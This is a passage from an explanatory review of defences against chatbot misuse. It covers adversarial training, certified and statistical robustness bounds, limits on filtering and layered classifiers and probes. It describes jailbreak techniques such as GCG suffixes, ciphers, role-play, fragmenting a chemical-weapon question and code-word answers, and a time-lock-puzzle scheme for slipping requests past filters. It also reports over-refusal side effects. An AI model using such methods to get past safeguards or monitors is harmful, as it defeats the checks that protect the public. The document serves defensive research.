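In all these tests, the researchers used attacks that they had not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to 12 published defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team adapted a general search method to each defence and ran it with plenty of computation. Against most of the defences, the attacks then succeeded more than 90% of the time.

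Three of the twelve defences relied on training. Circuit breakers failed on 100% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, aim to stop prompt injection. StruQ failed in every case tested, and attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks. Defences of other kinds did little better. The attack success rates against two that relied on careful instructions to the model rose from as low as 1% to above 95%, and the most resistant of four filters still let 71% of attacks through.

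The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the tasks, people collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Defences that withstand today's automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of adversarial training to fixed or weak sets of attacks, and compare these failures with early attempts to protect image classifiers. Training made those classifiers meaningfully robust only when developers kept searching for new attacks against the current model throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. Howe and colleagues' procedure meets this condition. CHASE comes close, since its attacker trained against the defender's original version, but the published test covers only one cycle. Neither team let an attacker design a method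 specifically to break the finished model, so neither result contradicts the re-evaluation.

The re-evaluation's success rates aren't comparable across defences, because the researchers kept each defence's original benchmark where they could. They also wanted to find out whether a defence could fail, and did not measure how much effort that took.

### Does more computation favour the defender?

Researchers disagree mainly about how hard a defence must be to break. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if a group of processors can break it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that real attackers have budgets, and that a developer can succeed by making an attack cost more than it is worth. If so, the important measure is how that cost grows as models get larger and training gets longer.

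Capability alone does not make a system robust. Howe and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which simple attacks defeated a superhuman program for the board game Go. They also compared language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (weights) on six classification tasks. Without adversarial training, the largest model was much harder to attack than the smallest when judging film reviews, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million when classifying spam.

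Adversarial training made the trend clearer and took little computation compared with the rest of training. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the computation from the model's original training succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used only 0.001% of the original computation.

Attackers can also spend more, however. Suppose the computation A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate grows with the computation D spent on adversarial training according to

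A ∝ Dˢ

If s is 1, doubling the compute used for defence doubles the compute needed for an attack. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

Two considerations favour the developer. In these experiments, the attacker had to run a new search for each email, while the developer trained the filter once. A universal jailbreak would remove that advantage. Attacking larger models also took more computation at a given level of defence, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. Their suggestion extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that attackers don't find a better method.

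Measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the second point is weaker for chatbots. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. The ready-made rewordings needed 2.8 times as much, and they still worked on 94% of requests. An attacker will normally choose the method that needs less computation.

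The attacks also take little compute. A full GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or between one and three minutes per request. Ten steps is a short search for GCG. Nasr and colleagues give 500 as the usual number, so GCG's success rates in the table are probably too low. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, without using the target's weights, worked on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter model from the next generation.

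### Letting the model reason for longer

As a defence, Zaremba and colleagues let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, do more step-by-step work before answering, without adversarial training for the tasks being tested. On most tasks with a clear rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring planted instructions, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more.

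The benefit was smaller against people. Forty human attackers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts are independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 99% chance of at least one success at the lowest level and a 90% chance at the highest.

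Extra reasoning made little difference when an attacking model could freely reword requests for help with misuse, and the attacker consistently succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the requests' ambiguity, since the policy allowed many of the reworded versions. They may be right, but the clearest gains still came on artificial tasks rather than dangerous requests.

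Later results are mixed. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when attackers could access the reasoning steps. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports the reverse of OpenAI's result in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Attacks succeeded more often when the models reasoned for longer and least often when they didn't reason at all.

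One possible explanation is that reasoning only helps models that are already fairly robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to such models, including those trained on attacked data, than to less robust ones. *RAPO* (2026) reports that models devoted more of their reasoning to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak worked, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. On this view, developers should train models to spend more of their reasoning on safety when a request is complicated.

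In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models and cast doubt on whether the written reasoning causes the refusal. From a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, a simple predictor estimated whether the model would eventually refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76–88%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after the first fifth and sampled several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed. About 74% of the apparent changes of direction in the text came when the outcome was already fixed.

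An early decision isn't a fault if the request is obviously dangerous or obviously harmless. But switching reasoning on made each of the four models better at either refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones, and worse at the other. The correlation in *RAPO* could then arise because a model that is already going to refuse writes more about safety. These findings come from open models of at most about 20 billion parameters, so they don't establish how OpenAI's larger systems reach their decisions.

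### What the training costs

The most predictable drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation it requires. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total. Training image classifiers this way can also take a lot of computation. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 classifier trained on about five billion examples, which correctly labelled 84% of ordinary images and 71% of slightly altered ones.

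Adversarial training can also make a model less useful. The CHASE defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and problem-solving scored out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Few companies would accept such a drop in a general assistant, so a commercial developer using the same method could expect less than the 43.2% reduction in harm. Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually did as well or better on ordinary inputs after training, but each had only one narrow task.

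The measured rate of over-refusal depends a lot on the test. CHASE's defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it refused more safe requests designed to look risky than it had before training, mainly ones involving fiction or role-play. The attacks used in training often had such framings, so the model seems to have learned to respond to the framing as well as the request. Ri and colleagues found the same tendency in several training methods meant to encourage careful reasoning, whose main effect was to make models refuse more requests of all kinds.

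Unequal side effects of this kind could widen gaps between groups of users. The CHASE results show one sign of this. On one of the two benchmarks, the average harm score for attacks that translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training, while the scores for attacks in English mostly fell. The new score is still low, and it measures safety, not how well the model serves speakers of those languages. To measure that, developers would need to compare the quality of ordinary answers across languages and dialects before and after training.

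### Which misuse it reduces, and by whom

Adversarial training is most useful against people who copy a known jailbreak or give up after a few refusals. They are probably most of the people who ask a chatbot for something harmful, and stopping them reduces impulsive or poorly planned misuse of every kind. A patient attacker who reads each refusal and tries again loses time but often succeeds. The published training methods that Nasr and colleagues tested all gave little protection against a skilled attacker who can run an automated search. Adversarial training gives no protection against someone who has the weights and retrains the model to comply.

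How much adversarial training helps also depends on the kind of misuse. Requests for help with a biological weapon are often recognisably dangerous, so developers can train a model to follow a clear rule. But one full answer may be all an attacker needs, and the people most likely to use it are also likely to be persistent. The training can delay these attackers and expose them to other safeguards while they keep trying, but developers shouldn't rely on it alone for this hazard.

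Fraud and cybercrime present the opposite difficulty because harmful requests can look like legitimate ones. A phishing email resembles an ordinary business letter, and code that tests a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's owner and an intruder. Attackers can remove the signs of bad intent from such requests, and a model that refused them all would be useless for much legitimate work. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that making the safety-trained Qwen3 model comply with cybercrime requests took about a fifth as much computation as making it comply with harassment requests. Still, every refusal hinders a criminal who needs thousands of messages, so even a partly reliable defence makes large-scale fraud harder.

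## What can certified defences prove, and does the proof reach a listed hazard?

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence provides a guarantee against every attack in a stated set, including attacks nobody has tried. Researchers have proved such guarantees for small changes to images and small edits to text, but not for free rewording, which is a common way of getting dangerous answers from a chatbot. A weaker kind of certificate, which bounds how often a model fails on a stated mix of prompts, is useful for a wider range of hazards.

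### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, as explained earlier, takes a vote among noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand when the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. From the vote counts, the developer calculates a lower bound pA on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper bound pB on the probability that it gets any one of the others. These give the radius

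R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the winning label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where each pixel value ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

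The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the classifier's answers can't differ much between them. In this example, a change of size 0.5 could at worst lower the winning label's share from 99% to about 91%, and a change of size 1 to about 63%. At 1.16 the share could reach 50%, and a different label might win. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds even against an attacker who knows every weight. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

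On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 9 steps to each of a thousand pixels. It doesn't cover brightening every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph by 2 steps, which few people would notice. A sticker on a road sign is also outside the radius if it changes hundreds of pixels by a large amount. The guarantee can hold for a wrong label, so a classifier that confidently mistakes a lorry for a bus will make the same mistake for every image within the radius. The random samples may also have given the wrong bounds, with a small probability that the developer sets in advance.

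More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The classifier they used for the smallest radius labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the one for the largest radius labelled 44% correctly.

Within the MIT taxonomy, this proof helps with part of one subdomain, lack of capability or robustness. It would protect a camera system against someone who can only slightly alter its input, but not against someone who can repaint a sign the camera sees, because that change can be larger than the proof covers.

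### Certificates for text

Small changes are harder to define for text. An attacker who wants a chatbot to help with a weapon doesn't need to hide changes to the prompt, and can add a paragraph of nonsense if that works. Early certificates therefore covered only attacks that added or changed a limited number of characters or tokens.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check, which uses a filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request and adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The system removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter labels that request harmful, the system will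 always block the altered prompt, whatever tokens the attacker chose.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the method provably caught 92% of a set of harmful requests and let through 97% of safe ones. The 92% is the filter's accuracy on the unaltered requests, so Kumar and colleagues could calculate it without running any attacks.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. Covering 20 tokens added at the end of the prompt takes 21 checks. Covering a single block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 2,000. If the attacker can scatter tokens, covering even three of them takes more than 160,000. A safe prompt has to pass every check, so more checks give the filter more chances to block it by mistake.

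The proof does not cover a request that the attacker has paraphrased, because removing tokens will not restore the original wording. The filter may still recognise the paraphrase, but without a guarantee.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomised smoothing to characters. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, gets an answer to every copy, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. The idea came from the fragility of the strings that GCG, the white-box search described earlier, appends to requests. Changing a tenth of their characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

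Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that at least half of the N copies fail is then

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N (for even N)

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α at 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α at 0.4 it works only 37% of the time, which is slightly worse than using a single copy. Voting therefore strengthens the defence only against attacks that random typing errors usually break. A harmful request in plain English keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so α may be very low.

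To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed, and always works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. In its experiments, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from tests with the GCG and PAIR attacks. This weaker assumption is more realistic, but it makes the guarantee depend on measurements of existing attacks, which certificates were supposed to avoid.

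The model must also answer all ten copies of each request, and the altered characters reduce its performance on ordinary requests. Robey and colleagues described this loss as modest, but *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that the changes can make ordinary requests unintelligible to the model.

A more recent method deletes tokens instead of altering characters. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the fixed, structural part of the prompt, delete random tokens from the rest, and train the model to cope with the gaps. A simplified case shows how deletion can lead to a guarantee. Suppose the system keeps 20 random tokens out of 100, and the attacker has replaced three. The chance that a copy contains none of the three is

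(80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 51%

Such copies are identical to copies of the original prompt, so if the model would have refused every copy of the original, it will still refuse a majority. With four replaced tokens, the share of such copies is 40%, which is less than a majority, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In tests on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of attacks like GCG from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character-level methods. The 1.2% rate was measured, not proven. The proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and a paraphrase may change nearly every token in the prompt.

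### Certificates for whole conversations

The bounds are even weaker for conversations, because an attacker can try something new at every turn. If a model is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least p at each turn, the simplest lower bound on the probability that it stays safe for all k turns is pᵏ. With p at 0.95, this bound is 0.60 for ten turns and 0.36 for twenty.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by grouping similar conversations. It bounds the chance of staying safe separately for turns within each group and for moves between groups. If a conversation spends most of its turns within a fairly safe group, the low bound for moving between groups applies only a few times. In a numerical example, the simple bound for 20 turns is 0.12 and the paper's bound is 0.24.

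The tests covered six models from 2023 and 2024. The certified probability of staying safe ranged from 0.28 (Vicuna-7B) to 0.55 (GPT-4o) over five turns, and from 0.08 to 0.32 over ten. A developer could not responsibly rely on any of these figures to rule out weapons assistance, since even the highest ten-turn figure is compatible with about two in three conversations ending in a harmful answer.

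The models did better than their certificates against Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates. GPT-4o stayed safe in 62% of ten-turn conversations. But Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee doesn't cover Crescendo. The guarantee covers only messages that differ from a reference message by up to five characters. It also depends on quantities that they estimated from 100 samples per group, after forming the groups from safe conversations. An attacker may take the conversation somewhere those samples didn't represent.

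### Bounding the failure rate

Statistical certificates address how often a model fails on prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 samples without a failure, the one-sided bound is about 0.3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives about 0.37%. When the number of samples, n, is large, the one-sided bound is close to 3/n, so a developer would need about three million samples without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

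A bound of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 failures in a million requests. It also gives little information about an attacker, who chooses prompts instead of drawing them at random. Suppose one prompt in ten million is a jailbreak that always works. A thousand random samples will almost certainly miss it. The bound will still be correct, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time. When skilled attackers search and find nothing, as in some of FAR.AI's tests, the result is better evidence about attackers, but the formula does not apply because their attempts are not random draws.

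Lower bounds on a model's failure rate are more informative about misuse. If a model fails at least 20% of the time on conversations that a simple program can generate, anyone who runs that program can expect to succeed at least that often. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, calculated such bounds for 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios. For each scenario, they had language models write questions related to a dangerous request but less harmful, then linked the questions that had similar meanings. They sampled conversations in four ways. One drew questions at random and sometimes added a known jailbreak, two followed links from question to question, and one adapted to the model's refusals.

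GPT-4o judged whether the answers were catastrophic in 50 sampled conversations for each scenario and method. The table gives the median 95% interval for the failure rate under whichever method produced the highest bounds.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1–17% | 0–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0–11% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21–49% | 43–72% |
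| Mistral-Large | 55–82% | 65–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 72–94% |

The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. Five of the six models had higher bounds for cybercrime. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block content. They also found that models often refused a question on its own but answered it in the middle of a conversation, so testing single questions underestimates the risk.

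These certificates are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Even if GPT-4o flags none of 50 conversations, the upper bound on the rate of flagged conversations is 7.1%. The intervals also bound only how often GPT-4o flags an answer, not how much the answer would help someone build a weapon.

Nazeri and colleagues found a way to prove a lower bound on the probability of harm even when harmful answers are too rare for sampling to find. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their algorithm steers a search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Each new one raises the total, which cannot exceed the true probability of harm. Given the definition of harm, this bound doesn't carry the 5% chance of error that a bound from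 sampling does. But it applies only to a single prompt and fixed settings, and small changes in settings can matter. In one example, the researchers saw no harmful answers at a lower randomness setting and four at a higher one.

The objection about random sampling is weaker for hazards without an attacker, because ordinary users don't search for failures. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of prompts and uses it to show that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information, although those prompts were adversarial.

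Researchers have used the same approach for fairness. In the hiring example, an employer could draw job applications at random, change only the applicant's gender, and bound how often the score changes. Such a certificate would apply directly to discrimination, but it would only detect the bias, and it would hold only while applications resembled those in the sample.

### Limits on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no filtering method, however well engineered, can provably stop every dangerous request for every possible model.

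Their main theorem concerns a filter that examines prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long calculation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle.
2. They write an ordinary-looking prompt and use the puzzle to decide between equally natural wordings. This works only if there are many possible harmless prompts.
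3. The model recovers the puzzle from the choice of words, solves it and answers the hidden request.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The researchers also prove versions for slower, more powerful filters. In these versions, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. Another theorem shows that a model's harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that examines the answers and runs for longer than the model. A similar barrier applies to filters that rewrite prompts.

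These theorems concern what can exist, and they give no estimate of how often a filter will fail on a commercial chatbot. Ball and colleagues constructed the models for the proofs and acknowledge that the models' behaviour is contrived. The main theorem assumes a filter that is weaker than the model and sees only the prompt, so the results do not rule out protection from filters as capable as the model or from safeguards that read its internal signals.

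The result about answers applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when it's easy to tell whether an answer is harmful. That is more encouraging for filtering explicit weapons instructions than for filtering their own example, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

Ball and colleagues defend the practical relevance of their work by pointing to Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money). A flaw in these contracts once seemed purely theoretical, but in 2016 an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. A milder version of their own attack also seems plausible without cryptography, such as a request in a code that a large model can work out but a small filter can't. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on a small filter alone, but they don't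 show that filters are useless, since most people who misuse a chatbot won't build a time-lock puzzle.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of specification

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe, which is far more ambitious than proving that its answers withstand small edits to its input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can inspect.

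For a system that controls a chemical plant, the world model could contain equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification could require both to stay below a limit. If the world model also included sensor faults and attacks, the proof would cover them as well as ordinary operation.

Critics object that many listed hazards have no comparable specification. Whether an answer helps someone build a bioweapon depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. The same explanation of how a virus spreads can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Chaudhary and colleagues similarly write that the desirable properties of language models often come from human ethics and "are not inherently formal". Nazeri and colleagues accept that nobody can list all harmful answers, so their proofs rely on an "oracle" to judge them, which may be a list of banned words, another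 model or a human moderator. Their bounds are therefore exact statements about what the oracle would flag, including its mistakes.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI accept that the specification is difficult to write, but reply that it doesn't have to capture everything people value. They say developers can write a cautious specification for one task, accept a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty, and use AI to help draft the specification and the world model for people to review. This answer is reasonable for the chemical plant but less convincing for a general chatbot, because a specification cautious enough to exclude all help with pathogens would also exclude help with much of medicine and biology.

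Proving something narrower helps in some cases. A laboratory could prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes a sequence on a prohibited list, whatever a chatbot has told the customer. The proof would not show that the list was complete, but biologists could review the list and extend it. The software around an agent can also enforce a rule against sending files outside a company, even if an attacker has misled the model.

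In a related proposal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would use a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, to check the actions of a more dangerous one. Ball and colleagues argue that their theorems limit this too, because a weaker checker can miss harmful prompts and even a stronger one can miss harmful outputs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the checker must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One answer is that a developer may have no choice, for example if a competitor has already released it. In that case a capable checker could still be worthwhile, but its developers would have to justify trusting it without a proof.

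## How well do classifiers and monitors stop misuse of deployed models?

Classifiers and monitors have no formal guarantees, so the evidence for them comes from tests in which people attack them. In the best published tests, they stop nearly all attempts to get help with weapons, and skilled people need dozens of hours to find a jailbreak that works reliably. They are worse at telling attacks from legitimate work that looks similar, and they can't take back an answer once someone has read it.

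### One request through the layers

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. They expect asking directly to fail, so they split the question into fragments, scatter them through a long and otherwise harmless document, and ask the chatbot to reassemble the question and answer it in code words.

The input classifier examines the request first, before the main model writes anything. It can block a plain question and many known ways of disguising one, but it may miss this request because no single fragment looks dangerous.

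The main model then reads the request, and its safety training may lead it to refuse. It has one advantage over a small input classifier, because it must work out the hidden question to answer it. But refusal training often fails against disguises it didn't cover.

As the main model runs, probes use its internal activations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Once the model has reassembled a question that was split into pieces, the activations may reflect the question's subject even though the visible text does not. A probe can still miss patterns unlike those in its training data.

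The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway. It can catch a harmful answer even if it doesn't recognise that the question was disguised. But it may pass an answer that uses harmless words in place of the names of chemicals, unless it can compare the answer with the question.

If a harmful answer reaches the user, the provider may still find it later. Offline review can use slower models or human reviewers and compare many conversations from one account, which might show forty failed attempts before the successful one. The provider can then close the account, but the person already has the answer and can open another account. Review is also weak against someone who spreads innocent-looking questions over several accounts.

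Stacking layers helps much less if they all miss the same attacks. For example, if three layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three when their failures are independent, but up to 10% do when their failures overlap. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and a determined attacker pushes them towards the worse figure by searching for a disguise that gets past every layer and then reusing it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs, plus monitoring of the model's written reasoning and internal signals.

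### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented system of this kind belongs to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how its researchers trained the first version on synthetic data:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
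2. A model without safety training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invented further attacks.
4. The researchers trained one classifier on requests and another on answers, and included ordinary harmless material so that the classifiers would learn to let it through.

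The output classifier updates its score with every token, so the system can cut off an answer mid-sentence. The developer can cover a new kind of harm by editing the constitution and generating new data.

The researchers then offered people up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. About 183 people actively took part over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When the graders required similar detail to the unprotected model's, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports combined.

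This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial chatbot almost useless. In many of the successful reports, participants exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by eliciting very long answers that scored points for their length.

A sample of the participants' prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its usual safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Even against a model with no safety training, the prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time.

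An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, was much cheaper to run. In Anthropic's own account, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

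So the months of human testing and the low refusal rate come from different versions. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025, which also concerned chemical weapons, provides some of the missing evidence. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

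The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker may have more than a week.

Stopping universal jailbreaks is useful even if some individual answers get through, because a person without expertise needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of several steps. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their best participant's results. In a simplified version with ten steps, where partial answers are worthless and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Both assumptions favour the developer, because an attacker can fill some gaps from a textbook,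 and a disguise that works for one step will probably work for the next.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking the first-generation system. The two methods that worked, both shown in the example above, were scattering a question in fragments and disguising the answer. Both made the model less competent. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

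The first change replaced the separate classifiers with one that examines the question and answer together. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the classifier also has the message that made those words code for chemicals. This exchange classifier worked better but cost 50% more to run.

To save money, developers put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheaper classifier checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. Because the cheaper classifier never blocks a request by itself, developers can make it oversensitive without annoying users.

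The third change was to use a probe as the cheap first stage. For each token, it calculates

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of the main model's internal activations at that token, and w and b are weights learned in training. A high z means that the exchange is probably harmful. The researchers averaged z over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. They also gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, because a harmful answer often has a harmless beginning and the probe should not learn to flag that.

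The probe uses activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

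The table compares the versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight CBRN questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that did so on all eight.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Cost of classifiers (first generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
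|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

It is fairly certain that classifier overhead has fallen a lot. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation and an 87% drop in refusals. The 87% figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by just under a third.

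The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions, the payments and the protected model between some of the tests. The final system's result is still impressive, since an estimated 1,736 hours of testing found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours.

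Published attacks have still defeated layered filters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

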